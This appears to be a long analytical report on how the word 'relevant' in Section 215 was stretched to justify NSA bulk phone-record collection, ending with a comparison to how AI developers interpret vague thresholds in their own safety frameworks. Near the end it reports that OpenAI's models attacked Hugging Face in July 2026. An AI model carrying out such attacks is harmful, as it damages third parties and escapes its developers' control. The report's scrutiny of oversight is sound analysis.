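The word "relevant" left open the unit, the comparison, the degree and the proof. The court chose the broader answer to each.

| Question | Narrower answer | Answer the court accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Each call record | "The whole production" |
| Comparison | One identified investigation | Investigations of all the terrorist groups named to the court |
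| Degree | A link to a suspect or a suspect's contact | "Some bearing" on the investigations |
| Proof | Specific facts about the records | Terrorists use phones, and finding their contacts requires bulk records |

The choice of unit mattered most, because it let the records of all calls count as relevant when only a few were useful. Kris calls the share of terrorist-related calls the "relevance ratio" and writes that it must have some minimum, but neither the statute nor the court set one.

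The FBI can open a broad investigation into an entire terrorist organisation, including its finances, members and plans. Kris thinks the FBI could have had thousands of these investigations open. He also thinks the statute's reference to "an" investigation allows for more than one, because US law generally lets the singular include the plural. Even one investigation of al-Qaeda might have been broad enough to support the government's argument.

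Kris asks whether the phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" should tip the balance when relevance is otherwise hard to resolve. The phrase lowers the standard of proof, which helps when the facts are uncertain. If the FBI has good reason to think that a hotel's records contain a suspect's name, it doesn't have to prove that they do. But a lower standard of proof doesn't settle what "relevant" means, and the dispute over phone records was mostly about that. Everyone could agree on how many calls were in the database and how few involved terrorists, and still disagree about whether the database was relevant.

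### Subpoenas and the problem of scale

The government's best legal argument was that courts had given "relevant" a very broad meaning long before 2006. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that in civil discovery, where the parties to a lawsuit demand documents from each other, relevant material includes anything that "reasonably could lead to other matter that could bear on" an issue in the case. A lawyer can therefore ask for a list of employees to find the one who witnessed an accident.

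Grand juries, which investigate possible crimes, have similarly broad powers. In *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a challenged grand jury subpoena stands unless there is "no reasonable possibility" that the category of materials will produce information relevant to the general subject of the investigation. The word "category" helped the government because it suggests that a judge should not examine each document. A federal appeals court said so explicitly in 2010 and accepted that grand juries would therefore receive some irrelevant documents.

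Kris doubts that this lets the government define a category as broadly as it likes and then justify all of it with a single relevant document. He contrasts the 2010 decision with one from 1994, in which Judge Michael Mukasey refused to enforce subpoenas for employees' entire hard drives. Mukasey applied the relevance test to the documents on the drives rather than to the drives themselves, partly because the government admitted that a keyword search could pick out the documents likely to matter. For phone records, however, the government argued that no search could identify the important calls until the NSA had all the records.

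Two cases about money transfers, both involving requests far narrower than the phone programme, show how much scale can matter. In 1987 a federal appeals court rejected Western Union's objections to a subpoena for records of transfers of $1,000 or more from its main Kansas City agent over about two years. Drug dealers often used the service, and the court accepted that the grand jury might see the records of hundreds of innocent people, though it let the lower court consider narrowing the request. But in 2007 an Arizona court threw out a state subpoena for records of every transfer of $300 or more to Sonora, Mexico, from anywhere in the world over three years.

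The government conceded that none of its precedents involved collection on this scale or for so broad a purpose, and that they did not show that courts would routinely allow such bulk collection in an ordinary case. This concession was awkward because Section 215 allowed orders only for things the government could obtain with a grand jury subpoena or another court order. The government read this limit as applying only to the type of record, and grand juries do subpoena phone records. The Center read it as limiting the amount too. It pointed out that Congress had added the provision under the heading "Additional Protections", which would be an odd place to authorise the collection of nearly everyone's records.

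The government argued more convincingly from the law's purpose. A prosecutor usually investigates a crime that has already happened, whereas a counterterrorism investigator may be trying to stop an attack by people nobody has identified yet. If the FBI could get records only about known suspects, Section 215 would be little use for finding unknown ones. That is a strong reason to let the FBI look beyond its suspects, but a weaker one for letting the government keep five years of records about people who are several calls removed from any suspect or have no link to one.

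The government also pointed out that fourteen judges had approved the programme and that the court had renewed it 34 times. This is stronger evidence if the judges reached their conclusions independently. Suppose a judge chooses the correct interpretation 60% of the time. If all fourteen decided independently, their agreement would favour the interpretation by about 290 to 1 (1.5 multiplied by itself fourteen times). If thirteen of them followed the first, it would do so by only 1.5 to 1. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, because each judge was free to refuse, but they heard mainly from the government and inherited a programme that colleagues had already approved. By the end of 2013, judges outside the FISC had reached conflicting conclusions about whether the programme was lawful.

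Another of Eagan's reasons was that Congress had renewed Section 215 in 2011 without changing the relevant wording, after the executive branch had offered members a classified account of the programme. Courts often presume that legislators who renew a law accept its existing interpretation. The presumption is weaker when that interpretation is secret, and the Center argued that it should not apply at all.

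### The rules for searching the records

Eagan wrote that she would not have approved the collection without restrictions on its use. The main restriction was that before an analyst could begin a search from a phone number, called the seed, an NSA official had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with one of the terrorist organisations named to the court. The official had to be able to state facts that would make a sensible person suspicious, so a hunch was not enough. A number from a captured bomb-maker's address book would probably qualify.

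Twenty-two officials could approve seed numbers by 2013. If they thought an American used the number, NSA lawyers had to check that suspicion of the number did not rest solely on activities the First Amendment protects, such as speech or worship. Approval lasted 180 days for these numbers and a year for others. The court set the standard but did not normally review individual seeds.

This brought back a requirement like the one before 2001, but at a later stage. The government obtained everyone's records first and needed suspicion only to search them. Kris describes broad collection followed by tighter limits as an approach suited to very large datasets. He also warns that these later limits are harder to follow than limits on collection, since an agency can't misuse records it never had.

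An approved seed opened up far more than one person's calls. The court let analysts retrieve the numbers in contact with the seed, then the numbers in contact with those, and then go one step further. Suppose each number has 75 contacts and none of them overlap:

| Step from the seed | Numbers reached at that step | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First | 75 | 75 |
| Second | 75 × 75 = 5,625 | 5,700 |
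| Third | 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 | 427,575 |

Real contacts overlap, since friends tend to call the same people, so the true total would be smaller. NSA technicians could also exclude numbers with very high call volumes. Without such exclusions, a single call to a popular business could link a suspect to thousands of its customers. But some people have far more than 75 contacts, which would raise the total. Nearly all the numbers in the example come from the last step. President Obama limited searches to two steps in January 2014, which would cut the example's total by almost 99%, from 427,575 to 5,700. He also told the attorney general to work with the court so that judges would approve seeds in advance, except in emergencies.

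Analysts examined far fewer numbers than the rules would have allowed. In 2012 the NSA used fewer than 300 seeds. At 427,575 numbers per seed, 300 seeds could have reached about 128 million numbers if none overlapped. According to Chris Inglis, then the NSA's deputy director, the agency reviewed about 6,000 numbers that year. It sent the FBI 12 reports containing fewer than 500 numbers in total. The records did not include names, so the FBI had to use other sources or legal powers to find out whose numbers they were.

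These figures support the government's claim that its staff never looked at most of the records, but they also show how few of the records turned out to be useful. They describe what the NSA did in one year rather than what it was allowed to do. In November 2012 the court approved an automated process that copied search results into a separate database called the "corporate store". Trained staff could search it for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without suspicion about each new search term. In the example, suspicion about a single seed could therefore expose more than 400,000 other numbers to later searches. Kris notes that it isn't clear whether the NSA ever used this authority.

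The NSA had also broken the search rules. In 2009 the government admitted to the court that an automated system had been comparing incoming phone records with a list of numbers, some of which had never met the suspicion standard. NSA lawyers had not done the required legal review of about 3,000 approvals. The government said that none of the violations were intentional. The court sharply criticised the government and added restrictions. By 2013, Eagan considered the problems resolved. The court had accepted a broad interpretation of "relevant" partly because strict rules would apply once the records were collected, but for several years the NSA did not fully follow those rules.

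### Objections from the rest of the text

The Center's other objections concern parts of Section 215 that are much less vague than "relevant". The law let the FBI apply for records and repeatedly referred to records that the FBI received, but the court's orders sent the phone records directly to the NSA. Kris thinks this may have been within the court's discretion, since security agencies can sometimes share data and the FBI might have had trouble handling so much of it. That difficulty would be a practical reason for the arrangement, but "Federal Bureau of Investigation" is not a vague term, so the court was evidently willing to depart from precise language as well.

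The orders also covered future calls. Companies had to hand over new records every day for about 90 days, after which the government could ask for a renewal. The Center argues that a record of a future call cannot be a "tangible thing". It adds that Congress set time limits in the parts of FISA that allow continuous collection but not in Section 215, which suggests that Congress expected one-off requests for existing records. The government replied that courts sometimes order companies to produce documents created after a subpoena. It argued that the alternative, a new application every day, would have created more work without protecting anyone.

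That reply works better for a narrow order than for a bulk one. If a judge finds that a suspect's phone records are relevant today, tomorrow's probably will be too, because they concern the same suspect. But the records of most people in the database didn't concern a suspect, so the judge could find their future calls relevant only by assuming that all calls are.

The Center's broadest complaint is that "relevant" excludes nothing under this interpretation. It accepts that a grand jury investigating a doctor for fraud could demand the files of all 15,000 patients involved, as one had done, but says a grand jury could not demand the files of every doctor in the country, indefinitely, in case some of them committed fraud. For the Center, the size of the request matters less than whether the facts of a case connect the records to that case.

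The government denied that its argument covered every kind of record. It said that phone records connect people to one another, so analysing them in bulk can reveal a hidden network, whereas a database of medical or library records generally can't. That distinction would protect many sensitive records. But payments also connect people, and Kris thinks the Western Union case suggests that the same reasoning could reach other companies' metadata. When a member of Congress asked in July 2013 whether the government could build a database of every Visa and MasterCard transaction on the same basis, Deputy Attorney General James Cole replied that it was "not a simple yes or no" question.

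## How the reading stayed secret and how it fared in public

The words "relevant to an authorized investigation" were public in the United States Code, but until June 2013 hardly anyone outside the government knew that it was relying on them to collect nearly everyone's phone records. For seven years, that interpretation appeared only in classified applications, orders and briefings.

### Public words, secret meaning

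The FISC heard only from the government. Robert Litt, the top lawyer for the director of national intelligence, testified that court staff almost always had questions about draft applications, and that the government revised them until it was confident of approval. This review could catch a careless application, but nobody had the job of arguing for a narrower meaning of "relevant".

Phone companies saw the orders but could challenge them only before the FISC. They could not tell their customers, so any challenge was left to companies whose own privacy was not at stake. As federal district judge William Pauley noted in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2013), Congressman Jerrold Nadler proposed in 2005 to let companies go to an ordinary court. The House Judiciary Committee rejected the idea. Nadler admitted that even his proposal would not help the person whose records the FBI wanted, because "He doesn't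 know about it".

The government had a good reason for secrecy, since terrorists who knew about the database might have stopped using phones. It would also have had trouble publishing the interpretation without exposing the programme, because saying that all phone records are relevant practically reveals that someone is collecting them. But the government could have published a more general version, such as "a whole database is relevant if a search method needs all of it". This would have given careful readers a strong hint about the programme, but it would also have shown the public how broad the meaning of "relevant" had become.

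The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog with access to classified material, could have examined the programme, but according to its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), all its seats were empty from the end of January 2008 until August 2012. Congress renewed Section 215 twice during that time, in 2010 and 2011.

### What Congress was told

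The government had to report twice a year to the intelligence and judiciary committees of both houses, summarising significant legal interpretations of Section 215 and enclosing the FISC opinions that contained them. These reports were classified, so other members of Congress needed special arrangements to see them.

Before the 2010 vote, the government prepared a five-page classified paper for all members of Congress. It stated that the programme's orders generally covered "substantially all" the calls the companies handled, including calls entirely within the United States.

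Members of Congress could read the paper only in secure locations and for a limited time, as Judge Gerard Lynch explained in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* (2015), the appeal from Pauley's ruling. The plaintiffs said, and the government did not dispute, that members could not bring staff or discuss the programme with them afterwards. Members usually rely on staff to compare a legal claim with the statute and the case law, so a member could learn what the NSA was doing and still have no practical way to check whether it was lawful.

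In 2011 the government updated the paper. The Senate Intelligence Committee offered it to all senators, but the House Intelligence Committee did not share it with other representatives. Dozens of House members first elected in 2010 therefore had no chance to read either version before the renewal.

Two senators tried to warn the public. In remarks that Pauley quotes, Ron Wyden told the Senate on 26 May 2011 that many of his colleagues in Congress had "no idea" of the executive branch's secret interpretation of the law. Mark Udall added that what most people thought the PATRIOT Act allowed and what officials privately thought it allowed were "two different things". Neither senator could say what the interpretation was, so listeners could not tell whether they meant phone records or something else, or whether they were exaggerating.

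Some people who took the warnings seriously went to court. The New York Times sued for the classified report to Congress. Pauley, who heard the case, read the report in private and ruled in 2012 that the government could withhold it because publication would help adversaries evade surveillance. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also sued, in October 2011, for records of how the government used and interpreted Section 215, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. FBI*. The public could know that a secret interpretation existed but learned what it was only through a leak.

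### Did renewal endorse the interpretation?

The government relied on the usual presumption about renewed laws to argue that Congress had endorsed its interpretation of "relevant" in 2010 and 2011.

Pauley agreed, because the committees responsible for oversight knew about the programme and the government had done what the law required to inform Congress. He called the House committee's failure to share the 2011 paper "problematic", but did not think it changed the result. Congress had chosen to oversee this kind of surveillance in secret. If briefings under that system could never count, Congress would have difficulty approving any classified programme by renewing the law behind it.

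The government also pointed out that courts do not normally count how many legislators knew about an interpretation. Members often vote to renew laws without reading the court decisions on them, and nobody treats those votes as meaningless.

Lynch accepted that point for ordinary laws but argued that secrecy makes a difference. People who dislike a public interpretation can complain to their representatives, so if few members of Congress have heard of it, probably few people objected. People cannot object to an interpretation they don't know about, so the lack of complaints is no evidence that they accept it. The widespread controversy after the leak suggests that many would have complained had they known.

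The oversight board also rejected the government's argument. It warned that treating these renewals as approval would undermine people's ability to know what the law is and to hold their representatives accountable for it (quoted in Techdirt, 2014).

It is also unclear what Congress would have endorsed, because the FISC had apparently not yet written an opinion on why everyone's phone records were relevant. Members who read the 2010 paper could approve of the collection, but they had no judgment on that point, published or secret, to adopt.

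Congress shared some of the blame, however, because some members who might have objected did not use the access they had. James Sensenbrenner, a principal author of the PATRIOT Act, told Pauley's court that he had not known the programme's full scope and would otherwise have voted against an unchanged renewal. Pauley called this "a curious statement". Sensenbrenner could have read the 2010 paper, and he had long served on a committee that received the twice-yearly reports. He may not have read them, or may not have understood what they implied.

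The renewals are therefore decent evidence that the leaders of the intelligence committees accepted the programme, but weak evidence that Congress as a whole did. The 2011 renewal is even weaker evidence of acceptance by Congress as a whole, because most of the House had no access to the updated paper.

### The leak and Pauley's ruling

On 5 June 2013, the Guardian published a FISC order that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. The order required Verizon Business Network Services to give the NSA all its call records every day from 25 April to 19 July. The government then acknowledged that it had been collecting such records in bulk since May 2006. The ACLU sued on 11 June. As a Verizon customer, it could now point to an order that covered its own calls.

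The first major ruling against the programme did not decide what "relevant" meant. On 16 December 2013, Judge Richard Leon in Washington partly granted a request for an order against the collection. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Klayman v. Obama*, he held that the plaintiffs could not pursue their claim that the NSA had exceeded its authority under FISA, and considered instead whether the programme violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

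Pauley ruled for the government eleven days later. He held that Congress had allowed only the recipients of Section 215 orders to challenge them, so the ACLU could not bring its claim under the statute. He thought it would be absurd for an illegal leak to give customers a right to sue that Congress had not given them. But he considered the claim anyway and concluded that the ACLU would lose.

He accepted that a single call record was unlikely to help an investigation. But he reasoned that the records were relevant together, because having them all let the NSA search comprehensively and instantly. He also declined to judge the request by its size. An investigator who could ask only for useful records would need to know in advance which ones were useful, which is what the request is meant to find out.

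That is a good argument for letting investigators collect more than they will eventually use. But the argument gives no limit on how much more they may collect, and Pauley didn't set one. He treated all phone metadata as one category and called it relevant because it contained some useful records. Anyone who can choose the category can make nearly any collection relevant this way.

Pauley also wrote that the programme's effectiveness "cannot be seriously disputed", and gave three examples. In each, the NSA's first lead came from monitoring a suspected extremist abroad, and the bulk records helped later:

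- In 2009 the NSA saw a terrorist in Pakistan discussing explosives with someone in the United States. The FBI identified him as Najibullah Zazi, who confessed to plotting to bomb the New York subway. The phone records supplied a previously unknown number for one of his accomplices.
- While monitoring an extremist in Yemen, the NSA found a connection to a man in Kansas City, and the FBI discovered an early plot against the New York Stock Exchange. The NSA then searched the phone records for more contacts.
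- The NSA learned that David Headley was working on a plot to bomb a Danish newspaper. The phone records helped to establish his foreign ties.

These examples show that the records were useful, but they are weak evidence that the NSA needed to collect everyone's. Once investigators had a suspect's number, they could have asked phone companies for records connected to it. This might have taken longer, and some older records might have been gone.

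The same problem affects the example that opens Pauley's opinion. Before the September 11 attacks, the NSA intercepted seven calls from the hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar in San Diego to an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen. The agency's equipment did not capture his number, so analysts thought he was overseas. Pauley suggests that phone records might have revealed where he was. But the NSA was already intercepting calls to the safe house, so in principle it could have asked which American numbers had called it.

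Pauley wrote that the FISC's one-sided procedures "are not ideal for interpreting statutes", and that the court's two declassified decisions on the programme did not discuss several of the ACLU's arguments. But he heard those arguments himself and still accepted the government's interpretation, so secrecy alone cannot explain its success.

### The oversight board's review

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published its report on 23 January 2014, less than a month after Pauley's ruling. Thirteen senators from both parties had asked for an unclassified report so that Congress and the public could have "a long overdue debate". At most three of the board's five members may belong to the same party.

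The board saw much more than the ACLU had. Its members received classified briefings from the NSA, the FBI, the CIA and the Justice Department, watched a demonstration of the programme at the NSA, and had access to secret FISC opinions and inspector general reports. They also met phone and technology companies and civil liberties groups, and held a public workshop and a public hearing, each with a former FISC judge. Intelligence agencies checked draft passages on the programme's effectiveness for factual errors but did not see the board's conclusions on it. The government reviewed the report for classified material, and the board said this review had not affected its analysis.

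The majority concluded that the programme "lacks a viable legal foundation" in Section 215 (quoted in Just Security) and recommended ending it. Part of its reasoning concerned the government's applications, which listed several terrorist organisations and declared the records relevant to the investigations of all of them. The board thought this was little different from declaring the records relevant to counterterrorism in general.

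The board also found that the programme "has shown only limited value", according to Broadcasting & Cable's *Executive Branch Board Nixes NSA Bulk Collection*. The board had not identified any case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. This conflicts with Pauley's view that nobody could seriously dispute the programme's effectiveness. The board's finding deserves more weight, because Pauley relied on the government's testimony and declarations, while the board could question officials and read classified documents.

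Seven years without a decisive success is strong evidence against frequent successes, but it does not prove that the programme was useless, because it cannot rule out a rare and important one. A programme with a 10% chance each year of making a decisive difference would have about a 48% chance of making none in seven years (0.9⁷). If the yearly chance were 50%, seven years without a success would happen less than 1% of the time.

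Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, wrote separate statements disagreeing with the majority's conclusion that the programme was unlawful and with its recommendation to end it. Brand considered the government's interpretation reasonable and thought the courts should settle the question. Cook also objected to how the majority measured the programme's value, since records can help investigators set priorities or rule out a suspected connection without stopping a plot. Her objection is fair, but these benefits are a weaker justification for collecting everyone's records than stopping an attack would be.

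The government did not have to follow the board's advice. About a year later, the board's assessment listed its recommendation to end the programme as "Not implemented", according to EFF, a digital rights group.

### The Second Circuit's answer

On 7 May 2015, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which reviews decisions by federal courts in New York, reversed Pauley's ruling on the statute. By then the FISC had renewed the programme 41 times. Lynch wrote the court's opinion.

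The court had to decide whether the ACLU could sue. ZwillGen's *Second Circuit Finds Bulk Telephony Metadata Collection Program Exceeds PATRIOT Act Authority* (2015), a law firm's summary, reports that the court found no clear sign that Congress meant to bar such suits. Congress had probably assumed that people would rarely learn about orders for their records, so it had no reason to decide whether they could challenge them. The court also rejected the argument that the ACLU suffered no harm unless an analyst looked at its records. Every time the NSA searched the database, its computers compared the search term with everyone's records, including the ACLU's.

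On the meaning of the statute, Lynch and Pauley drew opposite conclusions from much of the same material.

| Evidence | Pauley, 2013 | Lynch, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| A 1973 decision narrowing a subpoena for an accountant's files | Courts exclude irrelevant categories, but phone metadata is a relevant one | Even three filing cabinets were too much without limits on subject or time |
| Subpoenas for wire transfers and patient files | Courts allow large collections when nobody knows which records will matter | The facts of the case or a fixed period limited each request |
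| The breadth of counterterrorism work | Justifies a broad collection | Does not replace the need for a particular investigation |
| The renewals of 2010 and 2011 | Congress accepted the interpretation | Congress could not accept what many members did not know |

Lynch accepted the government's premise that Congress had borrowed the generous relevance standard used for grand jury subpoenas. Senator Jon Kyl had said the same in 2006, arguing that the government should be able to use the same techniques against terrorists as against drug dealers and money launderers. But a judge applying that standard compares the records with the subject of an inquiry, and the government had not shown that the phone records were connected to one. It wanted to store them in case a later inquiry made some of them useful.

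Lynch called this concept of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". The orders covered future calls and people with no link to a suspect, or even to a suspect's contacts. The government could not name a remotely comparable grand jury subpoena.

Lynch did mention one possible precedent, which was also secret. The Drug Enforcement Administration had used its own subpoena power to build a database of phone metadata, in a programme it had since discontinued. Lynch acknowledged that this might have required a nearly as broad interpretation of similar words, but nobody had challenged the programme in the case, so he did not decide whether it was lawful. The programme shows that such a broad interpretation could appeal to another agency, but because it was also secret, it is poor evidence of what the words ordinarily mean.

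Lynch reasoned that records must be relevant to something, and Section 215 specifies that this must be an authorized investigation. The government referred only to "counterterrorism investigations" in general. He wrote that it was in effect claiming there was one enormous investigation of terrorism, to which any record that might someday help was relevant.

The statute also excluded "threat assessments", in which FBI agents look for possible threats without needing specific facts. Even for an assessment, agents need a reason to look and a connection between that reason and the information they want, whereas the NSA collected phone records before anyone had a particular question. Lynch thought it would make little sense for Congress to forbid using Section 215 for assessments but allow it for something even further removed from an investigation.

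One objection to this part of the opinion is that the FBI could investigate an entire terrorist organisation, so the government could have met the literal requirement to identify an investigation by naming its investigation of al-Qaeda in every application. The government would still have had to explain why the records of people with no known connection to al-Qaeda were relevant, so the objection narrows the dispute but does not settle it in the government's favour.

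If phone records are relevant because a search tool needs all of them, the same argument could cover financial records, medical records and email metadata. Lynch quoted the board's warning that once the government can search through everything to find something, "everything becomes relevant to its investigations", and the only limit is what its computers can handle.

The government could again answer that phone records are unusually good at revealing networks. But Lynch pointed out that other statutes use nearly the same wording, including one that lets the FBI demand phone billing records with a national security letter. As Pauley had noted, no judge has to approve these letters; an official only has to certify that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation. If "relevant" meant the same thing there, the FBI could in principle demand everyone's phone bills without going to court.

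Lynch concluded that Congress would not have authorised such a large change with such ordinary words. Quoting the Supreme Court, he wrote that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes". He would have expected a public debate and unmistakable language, but found neither. Congress could still authorise the programme explicitly, within the limits of the Constitution. The court did not rule on whether the programme was constitutional.

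Lynch suggested that his court may have disagreed with the FISC partly because it had heard from both sides. In a separate opinion, Judge Robert Sack argued that the FISC might sometimes reach better decisions if a lawyer opposed the government. The disagreement among Pauley, the Second Circuit and the board's members shows that informed people could differ about the law, although the FISC's long series of approvals had made the interpretation look much more secure than it was.

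The Second Circuit found the programme unlawful but did not order the government to stop it. Section 215 was due to expire within weeks, and Congress was already debating what should replace it.

### Had the government given up on necessity?

The FISC had found the phone records relevant because it accepted the government's claim that bulk collection was necessary. In June 2015, Ken Cuccinelli told the court in *Movant's Supplemental Brief Addressing Effect of § 109 of USA FREEDOM Act* (Cuccinelli, 2015) that the government had since "abandoned" this claim. He represented private parties who opposed the government's plan to resume bulk collection, so this was an opponent's description of the government's position.

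Cuccinelli's brief compares statements the government made several years apart. In 2009 a FISC judge relied on the NSA's claim that an archive of metadata was the "only effective means" of continuously tracking terrorists' associates. In the ACLU case in 2013, an NSA official called the programme "one method" and wrote that the agency would "lose a tool" without it. An FBI official wrote only that analysing the records "can contribute" to preventing attacks. The brief suggests that the government either changed its mind or became more careful once it expected the public and opposing lawyers to check its claims.

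The government had softened its language, but "abandoned" is too strong. The same NSA official told Pauley's court that other means could not completely replicate the programme's "unique capabilities", and that ending it would increase the risk to the public. In May 2015, Lynch wrote that the government "vigorously contends that the program is necessary for maintaining national security".

A letter attached to Cuccinelli's brief is better evidence for his argument. On 11 May 2015, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence urged Congress to pass the USA FREEDOM Act, which would ban bulk collection under Section 215. They expected the bill's new way of getting records from phone companies to preserve the "essential operational capabilities" of the existing programme. If the government could keep those capabilities without collecting everyone's records, bulk collection was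 not necessary in the strict sense.

The programme may have been necessary in practice until Congress created a replacement, as a defender could argue, but that does little to support the government's interpretation. The need for bulk collection would then have come partly from a gap in the law, which the government could have asked Congress to fill years earlier instead of stretching the word "relevant" to cover it.

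### How the authority ended

Section 215 first expired on 1 June 2015, before Congress had passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which became law the next day. The act banned bulk collection starting 180 days later, and the government asked the FISC for permission to resume collecting until then.

Cuccinelli argued that the collection had no legal basis to resume. He said that when Section 215 expired, the law returned to its October 2001 wording, and that the new act had only amended that older text. The FISC rejected the challenge at the end of June. It disagreed with the Second Circuit, whose decisions did not bind it, and let the collection continue until the ban took effect in late November.

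Congress kept the word "relevant" in the new law, which could have invited another argument that it had endorsed the FISC's interpretation. The House Judiciary Committee tried to prevent this by denying in its report any "intent to ratify the FISA Court's interpretation of that term", a passage quoted in the *Movant's Supplemental Brief Addressing Effect of § 109 of USA FREEDOM Act*. The committee also described the changes as consistent with the Second Circuit's decision.

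The USA FREEDOM Act amended Section 215 and extended it to the end of 2019, and Congress later extended it by a few months. The authority lapsed in March 2020, except for investigations that had already begun. For new investigations, the law returned to its stricter form from before the PATRIOT Act.

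## Where the comparison holds and where it breaks down

In both the phone programme and AI safety frameworks, people with a stake in the outcome apply a public phrase to evidence that outsiders cannot fully see. The accepted meaning of "relevant" moved towards what the government wanted, even though judges had to approve it. The meaning of "significant uplift" could likewise move towards what a company wants, perhaps more easily, because the company needs no judge's approval.

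Nobody appears to have published this comparison. The closest published comparisons concern OpenAI's contract with the US Department of Defense, which limits the use of OpenAI's models for surveillance. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* cites Section 215 as a law that allowed mass collection. EFF objects that the contract bans only "intentionally" using the models for domestic surveillance, because the government has long said it collects Americans' communications only incidentally. Techdirt likewise complains of words "carefully redefined over decades". But under that contract the government would again be stretching words that limit its own conduct, whereas under a safety framework a company interprets its own promise.

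Anthropic has a clear stake in whether its models are found to cross a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of version 3.0 of the company's policy, described in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. Under the old policy, finding that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to slow down or pause alone, which he thought could be "extremely damaging to the company". He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result. His account of the pressure is stronger evidence than his defence of the calls, because only the defence serves his employer's interests.

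### Six points of comparison

| | Section 215 | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text? | Congress | The company that has to follow it |
| Does it bind in law? | Yes | Mostly not, though California requires major developers to follow the frameworks they publish |
| Did an outside body approve the reading? | Yes, the FISC | Usually not |
| What was hidden? | The reading and the evidence | Mostly the evidence |
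| Who can challenge it? | In practice, almost nobody before the 2013 leak | Anyone can object in public, and California can seek fines |
| What does a wrong reading cost? | Privacy, for nearly everyone in the country | A chance of catastrophe, or needless delay if the reading is too strict |

The two standards differ in the harm a wrong reading can do, which affects how soon anyone notices the mistake. Misreading "relevant" did certain but modest harm to a very large number of people, and the government could end most of it by stopping the collection and deleting the records. Misreading "significant uplift" may well do no harm, but it could also contribute to deaths.

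Suppose a company wrongly clears a model that adds a 2% chance of catastrophe each year (an invented figure). After five years, there is still a 90% chance that no catastrophe has happened (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90), in which case the decision will look sound. Mistakes about hacking may become apparent sooner, because a model can attack a computer without a laboratory or human help.

### Widening a power and avoiding a duty

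The government read "relevant" broadly to gain a power it would otherwise have lacked. A company has the opposite incentive with "significant", because a narrow reading lets it avoid a duty to add safeguards.

This difference depends partly on how one describes the rule. Anthropic called its original policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, so a narrow reading of the threshold also widened what the company was free to do. The more important difference is what happens if nobody decides. The FBI needed a judge's order to demand the records, so the government had to write down its theory and persuade the judge. A company that never decides whether a model has crossed a threshold may release the model anyway.

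An extreme reading of a legal power is also easier to recognise than an extreme reading of a safety threshold. When the government claimed that everyone's phone records were relevant, anyone reading its argument could see at once that the word excluded almost nothing. Under an equally extreme reading of "significant uplift", no model would ever meet the threshold. For years, that would look the same as a fair reading applied to models that were not yet dangerous.

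A company can avoid a duty even when the threshold is a number. Gallagher describes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* how xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the rule did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns against such practices, but given the two figures, xAI almost certainly needed an exemption.

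A wrong reading is also harder to correct when the vague term triggers a duty than when it limits a power. If "relevant" does not cover everyone's phone records, the government has to stop collecting them. But a company that concedes its model gives significant uplift still has to decide which safeguards are adequate, and it can interpret "adequate" in its own favour too.

### Hidden readings and hidden evidence

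Outsiders took seven years to learn how the government interpreted "relevant", but OpenAI disclosed how it interpreted its framework's wording on cybersecurity safeguards in the GPT-5.3-Codex safety report, on the day it released the model. Within five days, the Midas Project had publicly accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

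But OpenAI's defence depended on the claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, which critics could not check. OpenAI based this claim on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an older, less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. That is a reason to doubt the claim, though a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of whatever level OpenAI had in mind.

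The FISC heard sworn testimony from FBI and NSA staff and received regular reports on the phone programme, so an outside body with the power to refuse saw much of the evidence. The public saw neither the evidence nor the interpretation of "relevance". With AI thresholds, the public often sees how the developer interprets the threshold, but usually no outside body with the power to block a release has to examine the evidence first.

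A company can also publish a reading that leaves out the most important part, the standard it applied. For example, it might announce that a model does not give significant uplift without specifying how much would be significant. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, according to Gallagher, Google updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson first said that the existing ones applied, and later said that Google had done additional ones. The spokesperson did not explain in either reply what Google considers a material increase.

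OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks caused a similar dispute after the company's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. One way to meet the threshold involves exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that on a plain reading the models seemed to have met it. He acknowledged that the phrase might require more serious flaws, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. A Critical rating would have triggered OpenAI's promise to halt development. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report after its review.

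The closest parallel to the FISC's secret reading now comes from the US government's own oversight of AI. Semafor reports that the White House has asked leading developers to submit their most powerful models for a cybersecurity assessment 30 days before release, but doesn't plan to publish the details of its framework. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* argues that the government should disclose which capabilities make a model "covered", how strong the evidence must be, and how the director of the NSA decides. These questions are about the meaning of "covered", and the government could answer them without revealing its tests. Semafor thinks the government may not have worked out a standard yet. If so, officials will be deciding what "covered" means in secret, as they did with "relevant".

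### Reading a threshold strictly

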